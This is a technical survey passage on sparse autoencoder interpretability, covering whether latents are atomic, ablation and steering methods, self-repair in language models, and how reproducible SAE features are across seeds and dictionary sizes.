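### Whether a unit has to be indivisible

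Interpretability researchers disagree about what to conclude when a latent can be decomposed. Leask and colleagues ask whether SAEs find what they call canonical units, a set that is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). The Einstein latent does not meet this standard. The researchers doubt that any dictionary size will give such units, and they are not sure that canonical units exist, but they think SAEs may still be useful.

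Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, treats divisibility as a fault to correct during training. The method trains an SAE and a meta-SAE together and penalises the SAE whenever the meta-SAE can easily rebuild its directions. This matters for steering a model, because strengthening a latent that mixes two concepts also brings in the unwanted one. In Gemma 2 9B, an ordinary SAE had one latent for both baked cookies and web cookies. The new method separated them, and in GPT-2 large it separated "too" meaning "excessively" from "too" meaning "also".

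The overall improvement in GPT-2 large was modest. A measure of how often latents fire together fell by 7.5 per cent, and the average interpretability score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, with 51.6 per cent of matched latents scoring higher. The strongest penalty made latents fire together more often. Levinson thinks this penalty forced directions apart even where their overlap reflected real structure in the data. He also grants that it may be right to have a single latent for Einstein, even though the concept has parts.

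The opposing view rests on that concession. The two meanings of "cookies" share little except a spelling, so a latent for both is probably a mistake. But Einstein was a German physicist, and a network could represent those facts and still use "Einstein" as one unit, just as the shop sells eggs by the box. *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* makes a similar comparison with cells and organisms, which are both useful levels of description.

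The second analyser can also introduce parts that were not there. A meta-SAE is still an SAE, and according to the post it may learn common combinations with no guarantee that they are the network's. The team also compared two ways of deciding which latents share a part, one using the meta-SAE and the other a small ordinary SAE, and only about 29 per cent of the links between latents were the same. In the comments, one reader suggested that even an ideal dictionary might be compressible if the meta-SAE could ignore rare cases with little penalty. Another replied that an ideal dictionary would have no structure relating its features, so a meta-SAE would find nothing, but was not sure that such a dictionary is possible or desirable.

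The example of colours and shapes shows why looking at directions can't settle this. Two networks could have identical activations for the nine kinds of object, each the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction. In the first network, later neurons respond to colour and shape separately. In the second, each later neuron fires only when both parts of one combination are present, such as "red" and "triangle". A meta-SAE would find the same six parts in both networks, although only the first network uses them separately.

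Removing the red part from a red triangle would distinguish the two networks. The first would still detect a triangle but not its colour, while the second network's "red triangle" neuron would stop firing. For the Einstein feature, the first view predicts that the German part has much the same effect wherever it occurs, and that the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole. If the model uses Einstein as a unit, some outputs, perhaps the word "relativity", should require the whole direction, including the remainder that the meta-SAE fails to explain. A real model might do both, with some neurons responding to the parts and others to the whole.

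The closest existing experiment is a small one in the same forum post that edited GPT-2 small's predictions about Tokyo. Replacing the whole Tokyo latent with the Paris latent made the model place Tokyo in France and Europe, with French as its language and the euro as its currency. Replacing only some of the parts, by removing those for cities, Japan and names starting with T and adding one for Romance languages, made the model favour French and the euro but still place Tokyo in Japan. This result would be expected if the model reads language and country separately.

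The separation was far from clean, though. Before the edit, the model gave Japan over 300 times the probability of France as Tokyo's country, and afterwards less than three times. Adding a part for words containing "-us" instead changed Tokyo's country to France but left its continent as Asia, and the post has no satisfying explanation for this. The team had also tried every combination of parts and reported the ones that worked, for a handful of cities. It would be a stronger test to predict the effect of each part in advance and then check it in latents that played no role in choosing the parts.

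## Removing one feature and watching what the model does

When Newton blocked the red light at his lens, only red vanished from the spectrum beyond the lens. The interception check does something similar to a latent. The researcher predicts what the model will do without the latent, changes its strength, runs the later layers and compares the result with the prediction. This bears directly on the unit claim, because the later layers receive the feature.

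An SAE also leaves an error, so simply running the model on an edited reconstruction would mix the effect of the missing latent with the effect of the error. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, avoid this with a method they take from Templeton and colleagues. They compute the error first, change one latent, rebuild the activation and add the error back. Everything except the chosen latent cancels, which leaves

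edited h = h + (α − fᵢ(h))·dᵢ

where α is the new strength. Setting a latent of strength 3 to zero therefore moves the activation 3 units backwards along that latent's direction.

### What to predict, and what to compare it with

A useful prediction specifies what should stay the same as well as what should change. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* measures both with a ratio called ablation specificity, the effect on the target divided by the effect on everything else. If removing a "Golden Gate Bridge" latent lowers the score of "bridge" by 2 and the scores of unrelated words by 0.1, the ratio is 20. If the unrelated words' scores fall by 1.9 instead, the ratio is close to 1 and the edit has probably merely damaged the model.

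The prediction also needs to include the direction of the effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a toy network in which a latent matched a true feature but pointed the opposite way. Strengthening the latent pushed the output below zero, and the network sets negative outputs to zero, so the measured effect was exactly 0.0 despite the match.

The control is an equally large change unrelated to the feature. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) uses such controls in a vision model. They match the real change in size and position, and one also keeps the magnitude in every channel and flips only the signs. Models often respond weakly to random directions, so removing another latent of similar strength is usually a stricter control.

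*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) shows why the control matters. Removing the most active SAE latents from a recurrent reasoning network disrupted its behaviour more than removing directions found with probes did, but removing the same number of randomly chosen latents was about as disruptive. The network's behaviour depended on the latents, but not especially on the most active ones.

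The effect of a latent can also vary with the input. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) measures the effect separately in each context, because earlier studies had found that the same steering sometimes has the opposite of the intended effect. An average effect of zero could mean that a latent does nothing, or that it raises a score by 2 in half the contexts and lowers it by 2 in the others.

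### Zero, the average or a value from another input

Setting a component to zero does not always remove its information. Suppose a neuron has the value 10 on a true statement and 6 on a matching false one. The neutral value is 8, and zero is further in the "false" direction than the false statement itself. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put such changes on a common scale. If the experimenter sets the neuron to v, the dose is

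λ = 2(m − v) ÷ Δ

where m is the midpoint of the two values and Δ is the neuron's value on the opposite statement minus its value on this one. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 makes it neutral, and −1 gives it the value from the opposite statement. Setting this neuron to zero gives a dose of −4 on the true statement, which reverses the signal and makes it four times as strong. On the false statement the dose is +4, which strengthens the original signal.

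Replacing the value with the neuron's average is safer but can still go wrong. If the average is 8, the dose for the pair above is zero. But for a pair with the values 10 and 9.8, the dose on the first statement is −19, because those two values are close together and the average is far from both. The dose from an unrelated input's value depends on the input, and only a value from a matched partner always gives a dose of exactly −1.

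Zero is a more natural choice for an SAE latent, since most latents are inactive on most tokens. Setting a latent to zero may still produce a combination of activations that never occurs when the model runs normally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If normal activations fill a circle of radius 1, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle.

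Grant and colleagues found that three common methods, including SAE reconstruction, move activations away from their normal distribution. Some published experiments multiply a feature's strength by as much as 15. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an edit moves the activations and testing it in several contexts. The distance alone doesn't show whether an edit is valid, because a large change in a direction that later layers don't use has no effect on the output. A sensible limit for a latent is the highest strength it reaches on similar ordinary text.

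The researcher also has to choose which tokens to edit. Editing one position shows where the model uses the information, but earlier layers may already have copied it to other positions. Editing every position is a stronger test of whether the model needs the latent, though it disturbs the model more. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) leaves out the first position, where activations are often unusually large, while Jørgensen and Hansen include it.

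### Swapping one neuron in Llama

Ahmad and colleagues used matched pairs of true and false statements to study how four language models judge whether a statement is true. The statements in each pair differed only in the fact they asserted. For each pair, the researchers measured the model's preference for "true" over "false" on the true statement and for "false" over "true" on the false one, then added the two margins.

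In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the total averaged 7.78 over 532 pairs that the model judged correctly. Giving a single neuron in layer 18 the value it had on the partner statement reduced the total by 53 per cent, to 3.67. In each of the other three models, doing the same with two neurons reduced the total by between 54 and 57 per cent. The direction of the effect was predictable from the weights, since the Llama neuron's output raises the scores of "true" and "yes" and lowers the score of "false".

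The swap takes away the neuron's support for the right answer and adds support for the wrong one, so this result doesn't show that one neuron supplies half of the verdict. If the margin falls in a straight line as the neuron moves from its original value to the swapped one, setting it to its neutral value would remove only about a quarter of the margin. Even after the swap, the model still preferred the right answer on average.

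The Llama component was a neuron, not an SAE latent. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 3.9 million SAE latents that each fire on a single token. They predicted that removing such a latent would lower the model's score for its token. This happened in 178 of 208 layer conditions across six models and three families of SAE. The prediction was modest because it concerned single words rather than abstract concepts such as deception.

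### SAE latents against prompts and probes

Templeton and colleagues reported in 2024 that latents in Claude 3 Sonnet respond to abstract concepts and cause related behaviour. Later evaluations compared latents with simpler methods. *AxBench* (2025) tested how well different methods could make a model write about a chosen concept. SAEs did worse than simple baselines, and prompting did much better than every other method.

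In this benchmark, another language model gives each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that gets 0 on any of them gets 0 overall. A strongly steered model that repeats "baseball" in broken sentences therefore gets no credit for mentioning baseball.

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that poor labels were partly to blame. They chose latents in Gemma 2 9B whose activity matched the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, and tuned the steering strength for each latent separately. On several of the site's forums, steering with these latents worked about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, though prompting was still better. The pipeline kept only the 50 best matches, so the result may not hold for a typical latent.

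One of their results is more relevant to the interception check. Removing the pipeline's filter for latents that seemed likely to affect the output hardly reduced performance. Even without it, latents chosen mostly because they were active on posts about a subject could make the model write about that subject. Agreement between when a latent fires and what it causes is better evidence than either alone. Jørgensen and Hansen still call steering "an exercise in *controlled* damage".

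SAEs also gave no consistent advantage in detecting concepts. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 113 yes-or-no datasets. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data, then tested it on separate data. Adding SAE probes to the available methods slightly lowered average performance, although they chose an SAE probe for 14 datasets. The SAEs gave no overall benefit when training data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. When the test inputs differed from the training inputs, ordinary logistic regression often did better.

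Removing SAE latents has had some success. Kantamneni and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which, when labelled data were scarce, this method was better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions. Marks points to a classifier that predicted people's occupations partly from their gender. Researchers could identify latents for gender and remove them without any data labelled by gender. Marks also notes that simply deleting gendered words worked well, which makes the task less impressive as a test.

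None of these comparisons tests the unit claim directly. A prompt can draw on everything the model has learned, so a latent may be a real model feature and still steer less well than a prompt does. Successful steering shows that the later layers respond to a direction, but not that the model normally uses it. Some SAEs with partly random directions also did about as well as trained ones at causal editing.

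### A pathway the model does not normally use

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how a direction can pass an interception test without playing its supposed role. Its smallest example is a network that copies its input x. The network holds three numbers, (x, 0, x), and computes its output as twice the second plus the third. The output does not depend on the first number, and the second is always zero, so only the third determines the output.

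Suppose an experimenter thinks the signal lies along the direction (1, 1, 0). The network holds (1, 0, 1) when the input is 1 and (5, 0, 5) when the input is 5. Replacing the part of (1, 0, 1) that lies along this direction with the matching part of (5, 0, 5) gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. But the part along this direction varies with the input only because of the first number, which has no effect on the output, and replacing it changed the output only through the second number, which is normally always zero.

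Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John, where the model has to supply "Mary". They searched the neurons in layer 8 for a direction that carried the order of the names, choosing the one that changed the answer most when patched. They also searched the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how far the model's preference for the right name fell when they patched in values from a sentence with the names reversed. A fall of more than 100 per cent means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

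| What they patched | Layer 8 neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part judged irrelevant to later computation | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

If layer 8 normally carried the order of the names, replacing its whole activation should have had a large effect. Replacing it instead slightly strengthened the right answer. The residual-stream direction passed the same comparisons. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the layer's weights with random numbers and found a direction with a stronger effect than the original, so a search can find an effective direction even in a layer that has learned nothing.

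Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these directions illusions. They applied the test to the third number in the small network, which does carry the signal, and found that it kept only 20 per cent of its effect once they removed the part that the output ignores. That figure comes from leaving the remaining direction at its reduced length. If it is rescaled to length one, it has its full effect, but so does the misleading direction, because the network has only one output and the two directions become identical once the ignored part is removed. The test can't distinguish them at either length in such a small network.

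Wu and colleagues also point out that patching the layer 8 direction changed GPT-2's answer only 4.2 per cent of the time, which they take as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that several components may share a signal, so one can matter without reversing the answer. Whoever is right, the whole-layer result is strong evidence that the direction was not playing its supposed role.

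Grant and colleagues later showed that simpler edits can have the same problem. In one example, adding the average difference between two classes to an activation changes the network's decision by switching on a unit that is inactive for every normal input of either class. The same edit can also be harmless in one context and change the answer in another.

This problem is less likely with an SAE, because SAE training does not select directions by their effects. Working on the residual stream also reduces the risk. But a researcher who tries thousands of latents and keeps the one that steers best is again selecting by effect. That latent should then pass a test on new inputs, at activation strengths it reaches naturally.

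### When later layers make up for the loss

A latent can also seem unimportant when the model does use it, because later layers may compensate for its removal. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) reported that removing one attention layer from a language model led another layer to compensate. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured this compensation, or self-repair, for individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. If a head adds 0.5 to the right word's score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

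Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Part of it came from normalisation, which rescales the activation to a standard size before the model computes its word scores. Removing one component often shrinks the activation, so the rescaling amplifies what is left. This offset roughly 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. They advise against setting heads to zero, which changes the activation's size the most, and suggest holding the rescaling fixed as an alternative.

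Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that, for the sentence about Mary and John, removing the three heads that mainly supply "Mary" changes GPT-2 small's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from an original 2.57. Eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measure each head's effect before and after removing the three main heads, then rank the heads by how much their effect grows. This ranking put a known backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that uses only the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40 per cent, worse than chance. The compensation therefore depended on what they had removed, not just how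 much they had disturbed the model. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* reports a similar result for vision.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this apparent repair occurs because a later neuron was already cancelling part of the removed component's effect. They call such a neuron a counterweight. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a score, and a later neuron that reads the component's output subtracts 0.7. Removing the early component also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3.

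They tested this by changing the dose gradually. The response of a backup that switches on only when something is missing should stay flat and then rise, whereas a counterweight's response should change linearly with the dose. Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the response at doses in between with a median error of about 9 per cent of its range. Rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the response in this task.

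These results weaken Rushing and Nanda's conclusion that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation, but they mainly cover one task. Ahmad and colleagues also examined the heads involved in the names task. Seven of the ten heads that their edit could reach followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights. Some heads may still be true backups. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component while the model is intact.

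Under either explanation, a small effect in the interception check does not rule out a role for the latent. The researcher can repeat the test with later components held at their original values, or also remove the suspected backups. Someone trying to disable a behaviour would need to find those backups too.

### Recovering what was removed

Blocking the red in an impure spectrum still leaves some red in the yellow. Similarly, a concept can survive the removal of one latent, since other parts of the activation may carry the same information. Cho and colleagues found that removing a single-token latent often had little lasting effect with the LlamaScope family of SAEs. In 96 to 98 per cent of cases, the token returned to within a factor of two of its former rank among the model's predictions. They call these latents locally redundant.

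A direction that detects a concept perfectly may still be the wrong one to remove. In the example below, the first number minus the second is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, so a probe along (1, −1) classifies every case correctly.

| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | (3, 2), (1, 0), (−1, −2) | (1, 2), (−1, 0), (−3, −2) |
| Probe direction removed | (2.5, 2.5), (0.5, 0.5), (−1.5, −1.5) | (1.5, 1.5), (−0.5, −0.5), (−2.5, −2.5) |
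| Difference of averages removed | (0, 2), (0, 0), (0, −2) | (0, 2), (0, 0), (0, −2) |

After the probe direction is removed, no activation in one group matches any in the other, so the concept is still recoverable. The original groups have averages of (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which differ only in the first number. Removing that number instead makes the groups identical.

A commenter in the thread where Marks discussed the negative SAE results reported a similar pattern in real models. Directions from linear probes were good for classification but not for steering or removal, while the difference between class averages worked well for both. Once the class averages are equal, the best least-squares linear prediction is a constant. A non-linear rule may still distinguish the classes if they differ in another way, such as the spread of their values.

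After removing a latent, a researcher should therefore train new probes on the edited activations and on those in later layers. If a probe can still detect the concept, unchanged behaviour is weak evidence that the model does not use the concept for that behaviour. The evidence is stronger if none of the probes can detect it.

### Whether the model treats the direction as special

If the model uses a latent's direction in its computation, later layers should respond differently to that direction than to an arbitrary one. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) tests a related idea by counting the latents whose estimated effect on the output exceeds a fixed threshold. A trained SAE had 328 such latents. Replacing the learned directions with random ones lowered the count only to 225, and shuffling the learned directions among the latents lowered it to 170. Using a random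 encoder raised the count to 3,040, because nearly all of the roughly 16,000 latents were active.

A high count therefore shows that it matters when latents are active, but it is poor evidence that their directions are the ones the model uses. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* reaches the same conclusion about directions from a synthetic test with 50 causal features, where SAEs recovered none of them in any of 24 runs.

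*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* compares two ways of predicting whether removing a latent will raise or lower an output. Predictions based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to a very small change, were correct far more often than predictions based on probes. A direction's correlation with a concept is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how sensitive the model is to that direction.

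The weights can also be tested without editing any activations. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the input weights of later components aligned with the direction written by the neurons that carried the verdict. They compared each alignment with that of 2,000 random readers in the same layer. Components with stronger alignment responded more to the edits, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The alignment does not give the sign of the response and covers only direct connections.

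A similar comparison for an SAE latent would show whether later weights align more closely with its direction than with random directions. This would be one way to carry out the forum proposal to distinguish real latents from invented ones without using the dataset. If the weights did not align more closely with the latent's direction, successful steering would be weaker evidence that the latent is a real unit in the model, although the model might still use it indirectly.

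## Repeating the analysis with a different dictionary

When Newton's readers repeated his experiments with their own prisms, a result that also appeared with different glass was better evidence about light. The second-analyser check applies the same idea to latents. A researcher trains another SAE on the same layer with a different random seed, dictionary size, training text or type of SAE, and counts how many latents reappear. This mainly tests the privilege claim, because if sparsity singles out one dictionary, different SAEs should learn the same one.

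### Deciding whether two latents are the same

Latents have no fixed order, so the researcher first has to pair those in one dictionary with those in the other. The simplest way is to give each latent the partner with the closest direction, but several latents can then have the same partner. Suppose A₁ and A₂ in the first dictionary have cosines of 0.9 and 0.85 with B₁ in the second, and 0.2 and 0.3 with B₂. Both are paired with B₁, so both seem to have reappeared in the second dictionary. The alternative is to choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. This pairs A₁ with B₁ and A₂ with B₂, and only the first pair is close. On real SAEs the choice of method matters little. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tried both and got almost the same set of matched latents.

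The threshold matters much more. Most studies require a cosine of at least 0.7, or an angle of at most about 46 degrees. In a space of 768 dimensions, the best match among 16,384 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.15, so a match at 0.7 is not due to chance. But two directions that match at 0.7 are still far from identical, because each accounts for only about half of the other's squared length (0.7² = 0.49).

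Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, show how much the count depends on this choice. They compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens, pairing latents once by their directions and once by the encoder weights that determine when they fire. For one type of SAE trained on 5 million tokens, both methods gave 66.6 per cent of latents the same partner, but only 2.2 per cent also had cosines above 0.7 on both measures. With 50 million tokens, the figures were 83.5 and 28.9 per cent. The SAEs trained on less data reconstructed activations nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million tokens, so good reconstruction took far less data than a repeatable dictionary. Because a single percentage can't show these differences, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports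 three measures of agreement.

Latents can also fire on the same inputs but have different directions. Peng and colleagues use an identity that shows how. If a child feature with direction b is active only when its parent, with direction a, is active too, then

a + b = 2a + (b − a) = 3a + (b − 2a)

Each version has a parent part and a child part that are active on the same inputs as before. If a and b are perpendicular unit vectors, the cosine between b and b − a is 0.71, just above the usual threshold, while the cosine between b and b − 2a is 0.45. A researcher who compared only directions could miss a latent that had returned. Matching latents by when they fire avoids this problem, but the result then depends on the texts or images used. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compared several methods on a vision model and found that both kinds of matching ranked them in the same order.

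A third option is to compare the latents' effects. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed a latent from a network that processes images, then separately removed its partner from another seed's SAE. A pair passed if the two changes in the network's output differed by no more than half the size of the first change. Between 12 and 70 per cent of pairs passed, depending on the network, the layer and the size of the dictionary. Every pair that passed had cosines above 0.7 for both the directions and the encoder weights. But in the layer with the lowest pass rate, 208 of the 512 pairs with cosines this high failed, so matching weights are weak evidence that two latents have the same effect.

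### SAEs that differ only by seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared if its direction and its encoder weights both matched it to the same latent in the other SAE, with both cosines at 0.7 or above. Only 42 per cent of latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

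Even after seven more SAEs were trained on Pythia, on average about 35 per cent of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same independent 42 per cent chance of appearing in another SAE, only about 1 per cent (0.58⁸) would be missing from all eight. Some latents must therefore appear in almost every SAE, while others almost never reappear.

Latents that do not reappear in the second SAE can still look meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well when it would fire. The latent it was matched with in the second SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives "a pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features a model truly uses.

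Gerasimov and colleagues examined this split more closely by training 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. They called a latent stable if at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs contained a direction with a cosine of 0.7 or more to its own, and unstable if at most 5 per cent did. They then repeated the comparison with other types of SAE:

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
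|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The older L1 design was the most repeatable but reconstructed the activations least accurately. Its repeatability helps explain why some earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller L1 dictionaries, found that more than 90 per cent of latents were shared. More training reduced the share of unstable latents in the TopK SAE, but that share levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

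The unstable latents fired less often than the stable ones. Removing them did much less harm to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions, even though four times as many were removed. Their descriptions mentioned substrings 39 per cent of the time, against 11 per cent for stable latents.

An unstable latent can still reflect something real in the activations. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents from different seeds lay in much the same region of the space, and that this region had fewer dimensions than the one the stable latents covered. To test how this might happen, they made synthetic activations in 32 dimensions from 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs from different seeds found the other 80 almost every time, but the latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. SAEs can find the same plane but choose different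 directions within it. In such a case the privilege claim fails for the individual latents but may still hold for the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

### What different designs have in common

Changing the type of SAE is a harder test than changing the seed. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that different types are not interchangeable, so a latent that disappears when the type changes may still correspond to something in the model.

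Different designs can also fail in the same way. Suppose a network represents small, medium and large by the length of an activation along one fixed direction. ReLU and JumpReLU latents are both active on one side of a flat boundary, so one latent can pick out "large", but none can be active for "medium" alone. A basic TopK SAE separates activations by angle, which is the same for all three sizes. A researcher who tried all three designs would find no latent for "medium" and might wrongly conclude that the network does not represent it. Hindupur and colleagues cite evidence that some networks have features that depend on length in this way.

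### The case for atomic features

Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs vary with the seed but argue that a fixed set of features could still lie behind them. They call these the atomic features, and their postulate is that at most K of them, out of M, add up exactly to any activation. The requirement that the directions be distinct enough means that, for some fixed γ above zero,

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every list of strengths v with at most 2K non-zero entries, where A is the dictionary. The limit is 2K because the difference between two lists with K non-zero entries each can have up to 2K. If two such lists gave the same activation, their difference would give zero, which the inequality allows only when the lists are identical.

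In their uniqueness theorem, Peng and colleagues prove that a smaller exact dictionary needs at least 2K directions for some input if the inputs are varied enough. The theorem is easiest to follow when K is 1. Every activation then lies along one of M directions, so a dictionary with fewer than M directions must lack one of them and needs at least two others to build it. Proving the theorem for larger K takes much more work, and they checked their proofs by computer.

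For real SAEs, the more useful result is what Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, which concerns dictionaries that are too small and only approximate. Suppose a dictionary has room for m latents. It could hold the m commonest features and make errors only on inputs that contain one of the others. A trained dictionary that does nearly as well as the best possible one can't make large errors much more often than that, so it can't keep failing on a common feature. Peng and colleagues prove that it must then contain a latent close to that feature. The guarantee covers every feature i for which

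pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

where pᵢ is the share of inputs on which the feature is active, T(m) is the sum of these shares for all features rarer than the m commonest, and C is a constant. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so more features qualify, starting with the commonest.

But the guarantee is weak. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i², then T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the guarantee covers only about the first √(m/C) features. Even with C = 1, that is 100 features for a dictionary of 10,000 latents and 1,000 for a dictionary of a million. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share. The principle also assumes that no two features always occur together and that the SAE uses the right number of active latents. Peng and colleagues prove a separate version for parent and child features, which guarantees that the SAE recovers when each feature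 is active, but not its direction.

### Tests on two embedding models

The theory predicts that many latents in a small dictionary will reappear in every larger one, and that dictionaries trained on different texts will share the features common in both. It also predicts that sufficiently large dictionaries will contain general features as well as specific ones. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers, mainly so that a computer can compare texts. The models were llama-embed-nemotron-8b and Google's gemini-embedding-2. The team trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on embeddings of about 90 million texts.

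About 70 per cent of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match by direction in all five larger ones. Matching by when latents fire gave about 60 per cent for the Gemini model and 66 per cent for the other. For three sizes of Gemini dictionary, Peng and colleagues also trained a second SAE from another seed:

| Latents | Matched in a second seed of the same size | Matched in every larger dictionary |
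|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (91.8%) | 303 (59.2%) |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87.0%) | 2,974 (72.6%) |
| 32,768 | 17,856 (54.5%) | 15,881 (48.5%) |

The 4,096-latent dictionary therefore gives a more favourable percentage than the other two. But the number of latents that return keeps growing, as the theory predicts, even where the percentage falls. This partly reconciles the theory with Paulo and Belrose's observation that SAEs seem to diverge as they grow. Both can be right if larger dictionaries contain more repeatable latents and many more unrepeatable ones. In the larger dictionaries, the latents that fired most often were the most likely to return.

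To test the effect of the training data, Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five collections of text. Between 26 and 59 per cent of the latents in one dictionary had a match by direction in another, depending on the pair. For comparison, they used principal component analysis, which finds directions at right angles to one another that capture as much of the variance as possible. At most 15 per cent of those directions had matches. Only two of the ten possible pairs of collections had no source datasets in common, but even the dictionaries trained on those pairs shared at least a quarter of their latents.

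This comparison shows that not every method produces agreement on these data. It is less useful for deciding whether the agreement comes from the model or from the texts, because a principal component is usually a mixture that changes with the balance of topics. SAEs trained on embeddings from an untrained model would be a better control.

In the third test, Peng and colleagues looked for latents that matched known hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species. On average, latents in the two largest dictionary sizes matched both the general and the specific categories best. Some general latents disappeared at middle sizes and came back at larger ones. For example, in the smallest Gemini dictionary, one latent fired on between 88 and 100 per cent of the words in each of four groups, those starting with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". In the dictionary with 2,048 latents, the corresponding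 latent fired on only 24 to 39 per cent of the words in three of those groups, which now had latents of their own. The dictionary with 131,072 latents again had a general latent for "a", which fired on at least 93 per cent of each group, and it still had the narrower latents.

This return would be surprising if larger dictionaries simply divided concepts more finely, but it is weak evidence for an effect of size because Peng and colleagues also raised the number of active latents, from 32 in the smallest dictionaries to 128 in the largest. When they used 128 throughout, the general latents mostly stopped disappearing. This is consistent with the theory, in which too few active latents can force a parent and child into one latent. The change had less effect on the matches across sizes. With 128 active latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 59 to 64 per cent still reappeared in every larger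 one.

### Whether embedding models can stand in for language models

Both embedding models derive from language models, so the results are relevant to language models too. But an embedding summarizes a whole text, while a language model's internal activations belong to individual tokens, and later layers compute with them. No later layer receives an embedding, so these tests cannot support the part of the unit claim about how a network uses its features. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the predictions on a language model's residual stream next.

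The unstable latents in GPT-2 may be a problem for the theory. If several features share a plane, any three of their directions are linearly dependent. That breaks the condition on distinct directions whenever K is 2 or more, so the theorem no longer guarantees a single dictionary. Peng and colleagues argue that apparently curved or many-dimensional concepts can arise from atomic features that tend to be active together, and they reproduced such shapes for dates and colours from small sets of latents. Deciding between these explanations would require showing that the unstable latents in a language model settle into fixed directions as dictionaries grow, with a suitable number of latents active.

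### When agreement is evidence

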